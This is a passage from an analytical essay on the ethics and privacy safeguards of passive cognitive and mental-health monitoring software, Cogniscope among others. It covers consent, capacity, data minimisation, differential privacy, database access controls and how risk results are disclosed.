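Suppose 700 of 10,000 older users have dementia, and software detects it with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Under opt-in, 30% of the people without dementia enrol but only 15% of those with it. Under opt-out, 95% of both groups stay in. These enrolment rates are invented.

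| Result | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| People with dementia monitored | 105 | 665 |
| People with dementia flagged | 84 | 532 |
| False alarms | 279 | 884 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 23% | 38% |

Monitoring everyone who doesn't opt out finds more than six times as many people with dementia as monitoring only those who opt in, and a larger share of the people it flags have the condition. A health service whose only goal was to find cases would choose the opt-out approach.

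But finding people with dementia does not necessarily help them. If two thirds of those flagged refused a full assessment, as in the Indiana screening trial, 177 people with dementia would be assessed under opt-out, compared with 28 under opt-in. Opt-out would also flag 355 people with dementia who did not want an assessment and 884 people who did not have the disease. Many of these people would never have knowingly agreed to the monitoring. Since the trial found no clear benefit from screening, it is hard to justify monitoring them without asking.

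There are better ways to reach people who don't enrol. A doctor can offer the monitoring during an appointment, a volunteer can help someone install it, and the company can repeat the invitation a year later. Opt-in can also work on a large scale. According to Alzforum's *Mobile Devices Track Brain Health in 23,000 People*, the Intuition study recruited through emails, Apple's app store, social media, clinics and community events. But a large study can still miss the people at greatest risk, and opt-out would miss them too if they don't own the device. Erickson and Largent cite a 2021 survey in which only 61% of Americans aged 65 and over had a smartphone.

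Opt-in can also make research data unrepresentative when the people who refuse differ from those who agree, and the bias grows as more people refuse. Suppose 10% of the people who agree to take part have mild cognitive impairment, compared with 20% of those who refuse. If 84% agree, the true rate is 11.6%, so the study's figure of 10% is slightly too low. If only 30% agree, the true rate is 17%, and the study's figure is far too low.

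*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of research that reused existing health records, found that on average 84% of people agreed when asked to opt in. In the only study with a figure for opt-out, 96.8% stayed in. This gap is small enough that researchers can often ask for consent and still get useful data. Opt-out is easier to defend for reusing records, because an ethics committee can oversee the research and nobody has to receive a prediction about themselves. That doesn't by itself justify a company using opt-out for new monitoring that produces a score for each user.

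### When the ability to consent declines

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it is made. A person may be able to decide whether to share their step count but not whether to make a complicated investment. Capacity can also vary from day to day, and a diagnosis alone does not determine whether someone has it. In *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age*, Berridge and Turner (2024) criticise the widespread belief that people with mild to moderate dementia can't or don't want to take part in decisions about their care.

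Simon and colleagues describe a paradox in asking for consent to this kind of monitoring. Valid consent has to come before serious cognitive decline, but the decline may already have begun when the company asks. Even someone who understood everything at the start may later forget that the device is recording or who receives the results. They then can't withdraw, because they don't know they are being monitored.

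This becomes more likely the longer one agreement lasts. At the rate assumed earlier, about 41% of people with MCI would have dementia after five years. Some of them would still be able to decide about monitoring, but a company that asked only once would not know which.

A company should not use the software's score to decide whether a user still has the capacity to consent. In the earlier example, 62% of the people flagged do not have dementia, and many of those who do can still decide whether to be monitored. The company would also be ignoring people's objections to monitoring because of what that monitoring found.

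The ethics committees that reviewed RADAR-AD paid little attention to what researchers would do if a participant resisted. Muurling and colleagues counted 116 concerns in the committees' reviews. Data protection came up 16 times. Four concerns were about participants' competence, and only one, from Amsterdam, was about how researchers would handle confusion, suspicion or resistance.

One SERENADE participant found the sensor under the mattress, could not remember what it was, and unplugged it. Civitarese and colleagues list this among the technical problems as an example of improper handling, but it may also have been the participant's only way of objecting. Their project treats a refusal to take the weekly cognitive test as a possible sign of apathy. That makes clinical sense, but if the software scores a refusal as a symptom, anyone who refuses adds to the evidence that they are ill.

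### Five ways to keep consent valid

A trained person can check capacity by asking the user to explain in their own words what the software infers, who sees the result and how to stop it. This is the most reliable way to check understanding, but it takes time, and an automated version would be another cognitive test. A user who seems calm may not have understood. In the study by Mis and colleagues, participants with cognitive impairment were less worried about privacy in general than those without it, which could reflect greater trust or less awareness of the risks.

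Periodic renewal means asking for consent again, for example every year. RADAR-AD's patient advisory board, which included people with MCI, people with dementia and carers, wanted consent to be an ongoing process rather than a single decision at the start. If the company asks too often, people will agree without reading, so a yearly request with short reminders in between is probably better than a full consent form every month.

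If consent expires automatically, monitoring stops unless the person renews their consent. Without automatic expiry, a renewal request is only a reminder, and not responding counts as consent. But people whose memory is getting worse are more likely to miss the renewal, so monitoring may end just when it could detect something. A phone call before the expiry date would help, as long as the caller accepts a refusal.

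A person can also leave directions for what should happen if they can no longer decide. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* notes that monitoring devices are spreading faster than knowledge of how to involve older adults in decisions about them. *LET'S TALK TECH* (Berridge, 2024) describes a web-based tool that guides people with mild Alzheimer's disease and their care partners through these decisions together. In a pilot, 29 pairs (88% of those recruited) completed it and received a written summary of the person's choices. Care partners became better prepared and knew more about the person's preferences, while the people with Alzheimer's improved on fewer measures. A pilot can't show whether anyone will follow the summary years later, when the software may be able to infer things that neither the person nor the care partner imagined.

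Advance directions may work better for monitoring mood, because people with depression often recover and can set the terms while they are well. In the focus groups described in *Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression*, people who had recovered from depression wanted transparency and the ability to customise an app that would warn them of a relapse.

The last remedy is a supporter whom the person chooses to help them understand the options and express a decision, without deciding for them. RADAR-AD's advisory board also favoured this approach. It warned that requiring every participant with MCI or dementia to have a study partner could discriminate against people who live alone, and suggested volunteers as an alternative. Drawing on the study, Brem, Poon and colleagues (2025, *Ethical considerations in digital biomarker adoption*) recommend combining phone calls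 with remote technical checks to help participants without controlling them.

Supporters can have their own interests in the monitoring. A son who receives his mother's alerts may want it to continue because it reassures him, so he should not be the only person who helps her decide. A supporter can also end monitoring that the person might have continued. One SERENADE participant withdrew because their caregiver saw no clear benefit and found the technicians' frequent visits a burden.

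### Someone who agrees at 68 and objects at 74

Suppose a woman installs a memory-monitoring extension at 68. She understands it well and asks for alerts to go to her son. At 74 she notices the icon, does not remember agreeing to anything, and tells him to get rid of it.

Many healthy people would forget a setting they chose six years earlier, so her forgetting it does not show that she lacks capacity. If she can understand and weigh the decision now, her objection is an ordinary withdrawal of consent and the monitoring has to end.

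If she no longer has capacity, her son could argue that she wanted someone to watch for a decline she might not notice, and that stopping because of a confused objection would defeat her plan. This argument has some force, particularly if she wrote at 68 that the monitoring should continue even if she later objected.

But she is the one who feels watched now, and the monitoring is now of little use to her. Its purpose was to detect decline early. If her cognition has declined so far that she can't decide about a browser extension, her family will learn much more from a doctor's assessment than from another year of data on paused videos. The monitoring should stop, and someone should offer her that assessment.

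The woman with bipolar disorder who asked her sister to watch for mania will usually recover from an episode and can then say whether her sister was right to act. Someone with dementia is unlikely to recover enough to do this, so her family should give more weight to her present distress. An advance direction would count for more if the monitoring still served a purpose she had named, such as preventing fraud. Even then, her son should first try something that bothers her less, such as alerts from her bank.

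| Remedy | What it would do in her case |
|---|---|
| Capacity check | Show whether she can make this decision, though the recording should stop while she waits |
| Yearly renewal | Give her at least five earlier chances to reconsider |
| Automatic expiry | End the monitoring the first time she did not renew |
| Directions in advance | Show what she wanted at 68, if anyone asked her about this situation |
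| Chosen supporter | Help her understand what the icon is and say what she wants |

If consent expired automatically unless she renewed it each year, her family would rarely face this dilemma, because monitoring would continue only if she had agreed to it within the past year. The other remedies would mainly help if her memory got worse quickly after a recent renewal.

### Children

Cogniscope has a track for young people's mental health. Both the child and a parent should agree to the monitoring, and either should be able to stop it. A parent should not be able to overrule a child who objects, because the software infers the child's mood. The parent's consent is also needed for younger children, who may not understand that a record of their moods could last for years.

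Requiring a parent's permission can deter a teenager whose problems involve that parent. A developer can offer such a teenager a mood questionnaire or a way to contact a counsellor without continuous monitoring. Parents should not automatically receive the results, because a mood alert could out a 15-year-old who searches for help with their sexuality.

Parental consent should expire when the child becomes an adult. The company should then stop recording and delete the childhood log unless the new adult chooses to keep it. Otherwise, someone could start university with years of mood predictions on file because their parents agreed to the monitoring when they were 12.

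### Shared devices

A browser extension can't easily identify who is using the browser. Simon and colleagues call the accidental collection of other people's data "bycatching", and warn that a monitoring tool could attribute a roommate's cognitive decline to the person who installed it. That person might then see the roommate's health information without the roommate having agreed to anything.

Sharing a device also makes the results less accurate. Cogniscope's simulated users score 0.88 on average when healthy and 0.49 with early Alzheimer's disease. If a healthy husband and a wife with early Alzheimer's watched equally often on one account, their average would be about 0.69. That is above the threshold of 0.65, so software that used the average would flag neither of them. If the husband did most of the watching one year and his wife the next, the software could mistake the change of viewer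 for a decline in his memory.

Ethics committees have taken bystanders' privacy seriously when the device was a camera. RADAR-AD planned to include an optional camera, worn around the neck, that took a photo every 20 seconds. According to Muurling and colleagues, two sites left it out from the start and three dropped it after their committees' comments. The patient advisory board suggested giving participants a card that explained the study to anyone who asked. People in a shared household also need to know about an activity log, but they are less likely to ask about it because they can't see it.

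The simplest solution is a separate profile for the person who agreed, with recording off in every other profile. The extension can also show the question "Is this still you?" and discard the session if nobody answers. Recognising people by how they type would be more convenient, but the software would then have to analyse the typing of everyone in the household, including those who never agreed.

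### Pressure from family, employers and insurers

A designer or reviewer can test for pressure by asking what the person would lose by refusing. If they would lose only the monitoring, their consent is probably free. If they would also lose their job, an insurance discount or their daughter's goodwill, their agreement may be weak evidence that they want to be monitored.

Relatives often buy the product, as Janice's daughter does in the example by Simon and colleagues. The company should therefore let only the monitored person switch the feature on, and should suggest that they read the questions alone. It should not tell the buyer whether the monitored person accepted. Janice's daughter could still ask, but Janice could refuse the monitoring without having to announce it.

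Employers should not rely on workers' consent for this kind of monitoring. A manager may promise that refusing has no consequences, but an employee who hopes for promotion cannot check whether that is true. Consent is also doubtful when insurers offer a discount for sharing a score, because losing even a small discount can make refusal expensive for people with little money. Better wording on the consent screen would not help in either case, because the pressure comes from what people could lose by refusing.

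### A model consent sequence

The following sequence combines the remedies above for an adult who uses a memory-monitoring extension at home. There seems to be no published trial of the whole sequence, so a developer should test it with people who have MCI before relying on it.

1. The first screen states, "This feature estimates whether your memory may be getting worse. It is off. Everything else works without it." The user can continue, decline or ask to see it another day.

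2. The second screen gives the five facts about the inference on a single page, including the number of false alarms and missed cases.

3. The user makes a separate choice about each inference and each recipient, with nothing selected in advance. Agreeing to a memory score does not turn on a mood score, and agreeing to see a result does not share it with a relative.

4. The extension asks two questions, such as "If we flag you, does that mean you have dementia?" A wrong answer brings up a simpler explanation. After a second wrong answer, the company offers a phone call and leaves the monitoring off. It does not keep the answers or use them in a score.

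5. The user can name a supporter and write down what should happen if they later object or can no longer decide. Unless they choose otherwise, any objection stops the monitoring.

6. The extension asks for confirmation the next day and starts recording only if the user agrees again. This gives them time to think and a chance to change their mind after a visiting relative has gone home.

7. An icon stays visible during recording, with an off switch beside it. Simon and colleagues recommend this kind of indicator, along with regular reminders of how the company might use the data. A short message once a month is probably enough.

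8. After 12 months, the company asks for consent again. If the user doesn't respond to the message or a phone call, the recording stops. The company also asks again before it adds an inference, a recipient or a new use of the data, and leaves the addition off until the user agrees.

9. The user can withdraw with one click or by telling the company or their supporter, without a password or a reason. Recording and scoring stop immediately. The software does not treat the withdrawal as a symptom, and anyone who was receiving alerts learns only that they have ended, so that nobody mistakes silence for good health.

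10. The company locks the log and the scores for 30 days, in case the user withdrew by mistake or wants a copy, and then deletes them. It instructs every recipient to do the same and confirms to the user when they have. One of RADAR-AD's ethics committees likewise required researchers to delete all data that was not anonymous when a participant revoked consent. If the company has already used the data to train a model, it may not be able to remove what the model learned, so it has to explain this on the second screen, before the user agrees.

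## Limiting the data collected and the people who see predictions

People who consent to monitoring still depend on how the company handles their data. The company can record less, analyse the data on the person's own device, delete it early and restrict who sees the predictions. Each measure prevents only some harms, and a few protect people much less than you would expect from their names.

### Recording less in the first place

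Nobody can steal, sell or demand data that a company never recorded. A developer can decide what to record by working out which data the score needs. Cogniscope's score does not depend on video titles or mood reports, but the database Farooque and colleagues designed has fields for both. Titles can help to explain a bad result, because anyone may answer badly after a difficult video. A difficulty rating would also help to explain it, without revealing that the video was about bereavement, for example.

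Recording activity in less detail can also limit what the data reveals. In *From Packets to Patterns*, Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026) studied hourly totals of students' phone traffic, calculated from ten-second intervals. They acknowledge that 60-second intervals would have produced the same totals. An hourly total shows roughly when someone was awake, whereas ten-second intervals might also reveal the back-and-forth of a conversation.

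Recording less can make the software less accurate or harder to check. If the software doesn't record the type of device, it can't start a new baseline when someone buys a new phone. Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues collected no demographic information, because in such a small group a few details could identify a participant. But without that information, nobody can check whether their method works equally well for men and women. A developer should be able to explain why each field is collected and how much accuracy would fall without it.

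### Excluding sensitive sites

Cogniscope's extension does not record visits to domains on a fixed list of sensitive sites. A list like this can keep visits to a bank or clinic website out of the log. But the extension currently works only on YouTube, where a video about chemotherapy has the same domain as a cookery video, so a list of domains can't separate them.

A fixed list also reflects the developer's idea of what is sensitive and will probably omit the website of a local support group. Recording only on sites the user has chosen is safer, because a site that nobody thought about stays out of the log. The software should treat time on other sites as missing data, because an evening on an excluded site could look like withdrawal if it were counted as inactivity.

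### Removing content before transmission

According to Farooque and colleagues, the extension removes content on the user's device before sending anything. This can keep private text from the company, but the database still has fields for each video's title and identification number, and anyone can look up a video by its number. The system also sends the video's transcript to an outside language model, GPT-4o-mini, to generate the quiz questions. The company that runs the model could work out which video someone is watching, though not necessarily who is watching.

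A record of online activity can reveal a great deal even if it contains no titles or text. Two projects at New York University demonstrate this using only the information that is visible in internet traffic without decrypting it.

### What traffic reveals without its content

*Digital Phenotyping via Passive Network Traffic Monitoring* (Mahmood, David and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which students installed a virtual private network (VPN) on their phones for two weeks. Of the 38 students who consented, 29 provided usable data. The VPN routed all their internet traffic through a university server, which recorded the time, the amount of data and the hostname, such as youtube.com. The researchers could not see messages or tell which video a student watched.

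In 98.7% of ten-minute periods, the phone contacted at least one address that belonged to only one app. These addresses accounted for just 1.47% of the data the phones uploaded, so a small part of the traffic was enough to show which apps were active, although some may have been running in the background. One student had a regular daily routine and often played games. Another used social media at irregular hours and relied more on food delivery, including late at night.

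Software can compile a list of someone's possible symptoms from their internet traffic without reading anything they wrote. *CareNet* (Nef and Rodrigues, 2025) matches traffic from a home router with the nine symptoms that the standard American psychiatric manual lists for major depression. It counts the timing of food orders as evidence of a change in appetite, and long sessions of passive viewing as evidence of depressed mood.

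Seven of the students in the VPN study said they had sometimes switched the VPN off, for example while using banking apps. They evidently did not consider records without content harmless, even though most participants trusted the researchers. Others forgot the VPN was there, and most newer phones showed no icon to remind them. One student took a week's break from Instagram after seeing the tracking, so the monitoring changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

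*From Packets to Patterns* used the same method for seven weeks and compared the traffic of 25 students with their weekly answers about sleep, stress and loneliness. In weeks when students did more midday messaging and social media than usual, they tended to report worse sleep and more stress. More inactivity between 2 and 4 a.m. was associated with greater loneliness. These are correlations from a small group, and the researchers tested 70 patterns of activity to find them. They did not try to predict how any student would feel.

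The study is still a warning, because internet providers, employers and universities already handle the same kind of records. Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues know of no such organization that uses these records to infer people's health, but they point out that one could do so without telling anyone.

RouterSense, the wider project behind these studies, promises that "we do not know which participant generated which specific behavior". It also offers to give clinicians health insights and to detect cognitive decline early, which is useful only if the clinician knows whose cognition is declining. The student studies used a random identifier to keep each person's traffic separate. This hid the person's name but still left a detailed record of their routine, and a clinic would have to link the identifier to a patient to help them.

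RouterSense also has a home version, a small computer that connects to the router and monitors every device on it, including televisions and voice assistants. Its data can reveal when people go out and whether they have visitors, who may not know about the monitoring. Removing content from the data protects what people write and watch, but the data still show their daily routine, from which software can infer their health.

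### Processing on the device

Software can calculate the score on the person's phone or computer, so the log never reaches the company. This is increasingly practical. *MindGap* (2026) notes that language models with two to seven billion parameters can run on modern smartphones, and *Menta* (2025) presents a small language model for predicting mental health on the device.

On-device processing protects people from the company's staff, its vendors and anyone who breaks into its servers, but not from others in their home. CareNet does all its processing on equipment in the house. Nef and Rodrigues intend the results to help caregivers and clinicians observe adolescents, so a teenager's parents could learn of possible depression even if no company does.

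If a monitoring app contacts a memory clinic only when it flags someone, the person's internet provider can infer the flag from the message's timing and destination, even if the message is encrypted. The app can prevent this by sending a message of the same size every month, whether or not there is a flag. The provider would still learn that the person uses the service.

### Training a model without pooling the logs

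Federated learning lets a company train a shared model without gathering everyone's logs in one place. The company sends the model to each device, which adjusts it using the owner's data and returns only the adjustments. The company averages these adjustments into a new version and repeats the process many times.

The adjustments themselves can reveal private information. In a simple model with one weight for each search word, training changes only the weights of words the person has used. If the weight for "chemotherapy" changes, the company learns that the person searched for it. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018) describes two remedies. The device can add noise to the adjustments before sending them, or the developer can use cryptography to protect each device's adjustments.

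Federated learning does not limit how the company uses the finished model, which can score people who took no part in the training. A person's score also stays private only if their device calculates it and keeps the result. Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues suggest storing the shared part of a model centrally and the small part that learns the owner's habits on each phone. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) develops a similar approach in which users combine noisy shared information with their own private data. This would suit software that compares people with their own past behaviour.

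### Why noise can't protect a prediction about one person

Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular person's data contributed to it. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A method M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results E:

P(M(D) in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in E)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.5, any result is at most 1.65 times as likely with one version of the person's data as with the other. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise.

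This works well for published statistics. In the earlier example, software flagged 1,490 of 10,000 people. At ε = 0.5, a standard method would typically change that total by two or three. A published figure of 1,487 is just as useful as the true one. Each person changes the total by at most one, so the noise hides any individual's effect.

A nurse checking whether the software flagged a particular man needs a yes or no answer. His phone could add noise by sometimes sending the wrong answer. At ε = 0.5, it would send the correct answer 62% of the time. If the nurse received a flag, there would be only a 22% chance that the software had actually flagged him. Her estimate of his chance of having dementia would rise from 7% to about 10%, too little to help her decide whom to call.

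The company could still estimate the total from the noisy answers of all 10,000 phones, with a typical error of about 200, because most of the errors cancel out. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) explains that this kind of noise makes it impossible to determine one person's contribution with confidence. The noise is meant to hide that contribution, but the nurse needs to know it. At ε = 5, the phone would send the true answer more than 99% of the time, and the answer would be nearly as useful to an insurer as to the nurse.

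Noise also doesn't stop a company from applying a general pattern to an individual. In an earlier example, 30 of the 100 volunteers who often rewound videos and repeated searches had MCI. Differential privacy might change the 30 to 28 or 33, but a company could still conclude that a stranger with the same habits has roughly a 30% chance of having MCI. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) points out that preventing all such inferences would also prevent most scientific discovery.

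*RAPID* (2026) recommends measuring how accurately an attacker could infer sensitive facts from the released data. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) describes a useful check. Researchers remove 500 people at random before adding noise to the data, then try to guess facts about everyone. If the guesses are equally accurate for the people removed and the people kept, they rely on general patterns. If they are more accurate for the people kept, the release is revealing something about those individuals.

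A claim of differential privacy can also cover less than it seems to. The blog *Ted is writing things* explains that a guarantee may protect one day of a person's data instead of the whole record. If each day has an ε of 0.5, protection over a month could weaken to an ε of 15. A result may then be three million times as likely with one version of the person's data as with the other. The US standards agency NIST has warned that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to assess, and it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations do so.

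### Short retention and deletion

Deleting data early limits how much a thief or a court can obtain at any one time. A company could keep individual events for 30 days, reduce them to a monthly summary and keep 13 summaries, enough to compare this month with the same month last year. A breach would then expose a month of detailed activity instead of ten years. But the company couldn't recalculate old summaries if it later found a mistake in them. Farooque and colleagues do not set a retention period for Cogniscope.

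Deleting a person's data can easily miss copies and information derived from it. Cogniscope's design has separate tables for viewing events, features derived from them, rolling summaries, risk signals and predictions, so erasing only the viewing events would leave the risk signals and predictions in place. The published database code links sessions to users but has no instruction to delete them together, so by default the database software blocks the deletion of a user whose sessions are still on record. The developer has to write a routine that clears every table in the right order, and deal separately with backups and any copies that vendors hold.

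### Restricting who can read a prediction

A company that stores predictions can limit who reads them. Cogniscope marks its predictions as visible only to clinicians and relies on row-level security, a database feature that filters which rows each role can see. Users get a separate summary without the risk score.

Suppose a table holds predictions for Ana, Ben and Clara. The company has assigned Ana and Ben to a nurse named Patel, and Clara to another nurse. Three people who have permission to query the table each ask for every prediction in it.

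| Who asks | Rule for that role | What the database returns |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, a reviewer | Rows assigned to her | Ana's and Ben's predictions |
| Ben, a monitored user | None | Nothing |
| A support worker | None | Nothing |

PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the manual for the database software that Cogniscope uses, explains that a role with no matching rule sees no rows. This default is sensible because a forgotten rule hides data instead of exposing it, but it doesn't settle whether Ben should be able to see his own prediction.

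The protection depends on how the developer writes the rule. If the rule checked only Cogniscope's "clinician only" mark, every clinician in the system could read every prediction, including Clara's. Adding a rule can also widen access, because by default the database shows someone a row if any rule that applies to their role allows it. If a developer fixing a fault added a temporary rule that let every role see everything, it would override Patel's stricter rule until somebody removed it.

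### What database rules can't stop

The rules don't apply to the database's most powerful administrators, to any role with a special exemption or, normally, to the owner of the table. The owner can choose to be bound by the rules but can also switch them off. A complete backup contains every prediction, and the rules don't protect the file once someone has copied it.

Staff may also be able to infer what is in a row they can't read. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, certain consistency checks ignore row-level security and can leak information. If the database allows only one open flag per person, an employee with permission to add flags could try to add one for a neighbour, and an error message would reveal that the neighbour already had one.

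A thief who steals Patel's password can read the same two predictions as Patel, while a thief with an administrator's password can read them all. Cogniscope encrypts its stored data, which helps if someone steals a disk but not if someone steals a password, because the database decrypts the data for any valid login.

Access rules don't protect predictions from a court order, because a court can require the company to hand over any predictions it can read. If another company buys the business, the new owner can also change the rules. A developer can reduce this risk by promising in its contract with users to delete their predictions before a sale unless they agree to the transfer. The same promise should cover any policy change that would let new people see existing predictions.

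### Reviewers who defer to the score

Cogniscope requires a human to review any clinical interpretation of a prediction. The reviewer can correct mistakes only by using information the software doesn't have. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials dismissed almost two thirds of the monitoring software's alerts, probably because they could read the sentence that had triggered each one. A nurse looking at slow answers and skipped videos can't tell whether the viewer was ill or cooking dinner, and so may be tempted to trust the score.

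Suppose a reviewer examines the 1,490 flags from the earlier example, of which 560 are correct. If a careful reviewer dismisses 70% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 10% of the correct flags (both percentages are invented), 504 correct flags and 279 false alarms remain. The share of flags that are correct rises from 38% to 64%. If the reviewer accepts half of the flags without examining them and reviews the rest carefully, the share rises only to 47%.

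Reviewing 1,490 flags carefully, at ten minutes each, would also take about 248 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. A company that employs too few reviewers will push them towards accepting whatever the software flags.

Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and ignore the software. In the trial that searched medical records for undetected dementia, doctors who saw only the software's flags diagnosed no more patients than doctors giving usual care. To encourage independent judgement, the reviewer could phone the person and record an opinion before seeing the score. The call can also reveal other explanations for a change in online activity, such as a new phone or a bereavement.

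### Evidence an auditor should ask for

A written policy shows only what a company intends to do. An outside auditor should ask for evidence that the safeguards work and repeat the technical tests after each major update.

| Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The purpose of every field and the accuracy lost without it | Fields that "may be useful later" |
| A month of network traffic from test devices, including one with a flagged account | Connections the developer did not disclose |
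| Results of the same query under every role | A role that sees predictions it doesn't need |
| Names of the people and programs that can bypass the rules | Shared administrator passwords |
| A log of who read each prediction, when and why, which administrators can't edit | A log that covers changes but not reading |
| The result of deleting a test user | Copies in summaries, backups or vendors' systems |
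| Review times and reviewers' decisions, including on false alarms the auditor has planted | Reviewers who confirm nearly everything within seconds |
| For differential privacy, the value of ε, what it covers and the total over a year | No figure for ε |

Cogniscope would not yet pass a check on who has read predictions, because none of its 18 tables records this. One table records follow-up actions, but if a clinician read a neighbour's prediction and took no action, the tables would contain no trace of it. Row-level security doesn't fill this gap, because it controls what people can see without recording what they looked at.

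### Restricting a prediction or never calculating it

Restricted access suits a person who has asked for an early warning and wants a nurse to check it. For everyone else, not calculating the score is safer, because then there is no prediction for an administrator to read, a thief to steal or a court to demand. This gives up a chance to detect an illness early, but that loss is small with a score like Cogniscope's, which nobody has shown to work on people.

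A company that decides not to calculate scores can still calculate them later if it keeps the logs. *OAK-Mind* (2026) uses language models to infer changes in mental health from passive data without training them for the task. With a method like this, a platform could score years of old logs without first recruiting volunteers and collecting their diagnoses. Deciding not to calculate scores therefore gives lasting protection only if the company also deletes the logs or never records them.

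Someone who wants a warning without a reviewer can instead have their device calculate the score when they ask for it, show them the result and delete the detailed events used to calculate it. The company learns nothing, but nobody else checks the score, so the person has to decide alone whether to see a doctor.

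## Deciding what the monitored person is told

Software can calculate a score on a person's own device and show it only to them. If a company holds the score instead and a reviewer reads it, the company has to decide how much to tell the person, and Cogniscope's rule is to tell them very little.

The design shows users only phrases such as "stable", "minor change observed" and "pattern worth monitoring". Farooque and colleagues state that users never see a disease name, a raw risk score or a diagnostic conclusion. Reviewers see the prediction, and a raised risk signal starts a follow-up procedure. The viewer in the earlier example, who scored 0.64, might therefore read "pattern worth monitoring" while a clinician sees that the software has flagged him for MCI.

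Cogniscope's rules sort viewing sessions into categories and assign an action to most categories. For example, someone who finishes most of a video but answers questions slowly and often wrongly gets simpler content, and might never learn why. The developers have worked only with simulated users, so they don't know how real people would understand the phrases used in the rules.

### The argument for neutral wording

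The case for keeping predictions from users rests on four premises:

1. The prediction is uncertain.
2. People read a score as a diagnosis.
3. A mistaken belief about one's own mind does harm.
4. A clinician can explain the result properly.

If all four are true, a company can prevent a lot of needless fear by telling people only how their behaviour has changed and leaving the interpretation to a clinician.

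In the earlier example, 62 of every 100 people flagged did not have dementia. A prediction this uncertain can mislead the reviewer as easily as the user, so uncertainty alone does not justify telling the user less. The company can also state how uncertain the result is.

Raw scores are easy to misread. Someone who sees a score of 0.64 might wrongly think it means he has 64% of a normal memory or a 64% chance of being ill. This is a good reason to hide the score, but a weaker reason to hide what a flag means, because most adults can understand "about 38 of every 100 people we flag have dementia."

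A clinician can explain a result only in a conversation, and a user who has read "minor change observed" has no obvious reason to start one. Good explanations also take time. In *CONNECT4 APOE* (Wood, Langbaum and colleagues, 2026), genetic counsellors told 598 older adults about a gene that affects their risk of Alzheimer's disease, in sessions that averaged 59 minutes. At that rate, explaining all 1,490 flags in the earlier example would take one person about 37 weeks of full-time work.

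### The argument against it

Neutral wording hides from people what others have concluded about their minds. This would matter even if the conclusion never caused any trouble, because most people would object to a stranger knowing that their memory might be failing when they didn't know it themselves. Neutral wording also removes the easiest way to correct a mistake. The viewer who scored 0.64 may remember that he was cooking that evening, but he can't explain this to the reviewer if he doesn't know he was flagged.

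Vague phrases such as "pattern worth monitoring" can also mislead users, leading some to ignore them and others to worry too much. "Stable" sounds like good news, but if the software missed as many cases as in the earlier example, one in five people with dementia would see it. Users may also work out that only flagged people see "pattern worth monitoring", and they will then read it as a flag, without the explanation that should come with one.

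A soft message may delay help because it suggests watching and waiting, which is especially risky in severe depression.

Soft wording can also hide what a system is for. Someone who installed Cogniscope's extension to improve their focus would probably take "minor change observed" as a comment on their concentration. A company has its own reason to use such wording, since naming a disease could subject the product to medical device rules.

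### How much distress the news causes

The best evidence on whether such news harms people comes from Alzheimer's research. The APOE gene has a variant, ε4, that raises the risk of the disease without making it certain. Doctors long advised against telling healthy people whether they carry it, mainly because they feared the emotional effect, which the REVEAL trials measured.

*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) tested 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's. Researchers randomly chose 111 to learn their genotype and gave the other 51 only a risk estimate based on age, sex and family history. Over the following year, the two groups had almost identical average scores for anxiety and depression.

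The researchers also measured distress about the test itself, on a scale from 0 to 75. A score of 20 or more can indicate a serious problem.

| Group | After six weeks | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned that they carry ε4 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Learned that they do not | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Did not learn their result | 6.7 | 8.9 | 7.7 |

Bad results caused a modest rise in distress at six weeks that soon faded, while good results brought lasting relief. Of the people who did not learn their result, 16% left the study, compared with 5% of those who did. Some of those who did not learn it were dissatisfied because they had wanted to know.

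A much larger study, *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress* (Grill, Raman and colleagues, 2026), followed 3,414 healthy people who learned their genotype and the result of a brain scan for amyloid. One to three days later, average distress on the same scale was 6.5 after a clear scan, 8.8 after an intermediate result and 10.5 after a raised result. Even people with a raised result and two copies of ε4 averaged only 14.1.

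The intermediate result is the closest match in these studies to a message like "pattern worth monitoring", and it caused intermediate worry rather than panic. But a trained investigator told these people in person that their risk was higher than after a clear scan and lower than after a raised one, whereas Cogniscope's phrase gives the user no such comparison. Even a mild message about dementia may still upset people. *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk*, a survey, found that an imaginary low-risk result made people feel worried and sad, though some may have misunderstood the scenario.

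Averages can also hide people who take the news badly. The review *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* describes a study of 76 people who learned their genotype. A month later, 8 of the 27 carriers said they felt depressed, and 4 still did after ten months. None of the non-carriers did. Small trials also can't rule out rare severe reactions. Even if none of the 53 carriers in the first REVEAL trial had reacted severely, the true rate could still have been about 5%, or 75 people among 1,490.

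Most people who received a proper explanation did not mistake a risk for a diagnosis. Before learning their genotype, participants in the trial by Wood and colleagues estimated their chance of developing Alzheimer's at about 47% on average. Within a week of the session in which they learned it, that estimate had fallen by about 15 percentage points, even though 73% carried ε4. Many had apparently feared a higher risk than they had, and a company that withholds its risk estimates leaves such fears in place.

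### How the news can affect memory itself

Disclosure may cause harms other than distress. In *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance*, Lineweaver, Bondi and colleagues (2014) tested 144 older adults with normal cognition, about half of whom knew their APOE genotype. Participants heard two short stories containing 50 ideas in total and recalled as many as they could, immediately and half an hour later.

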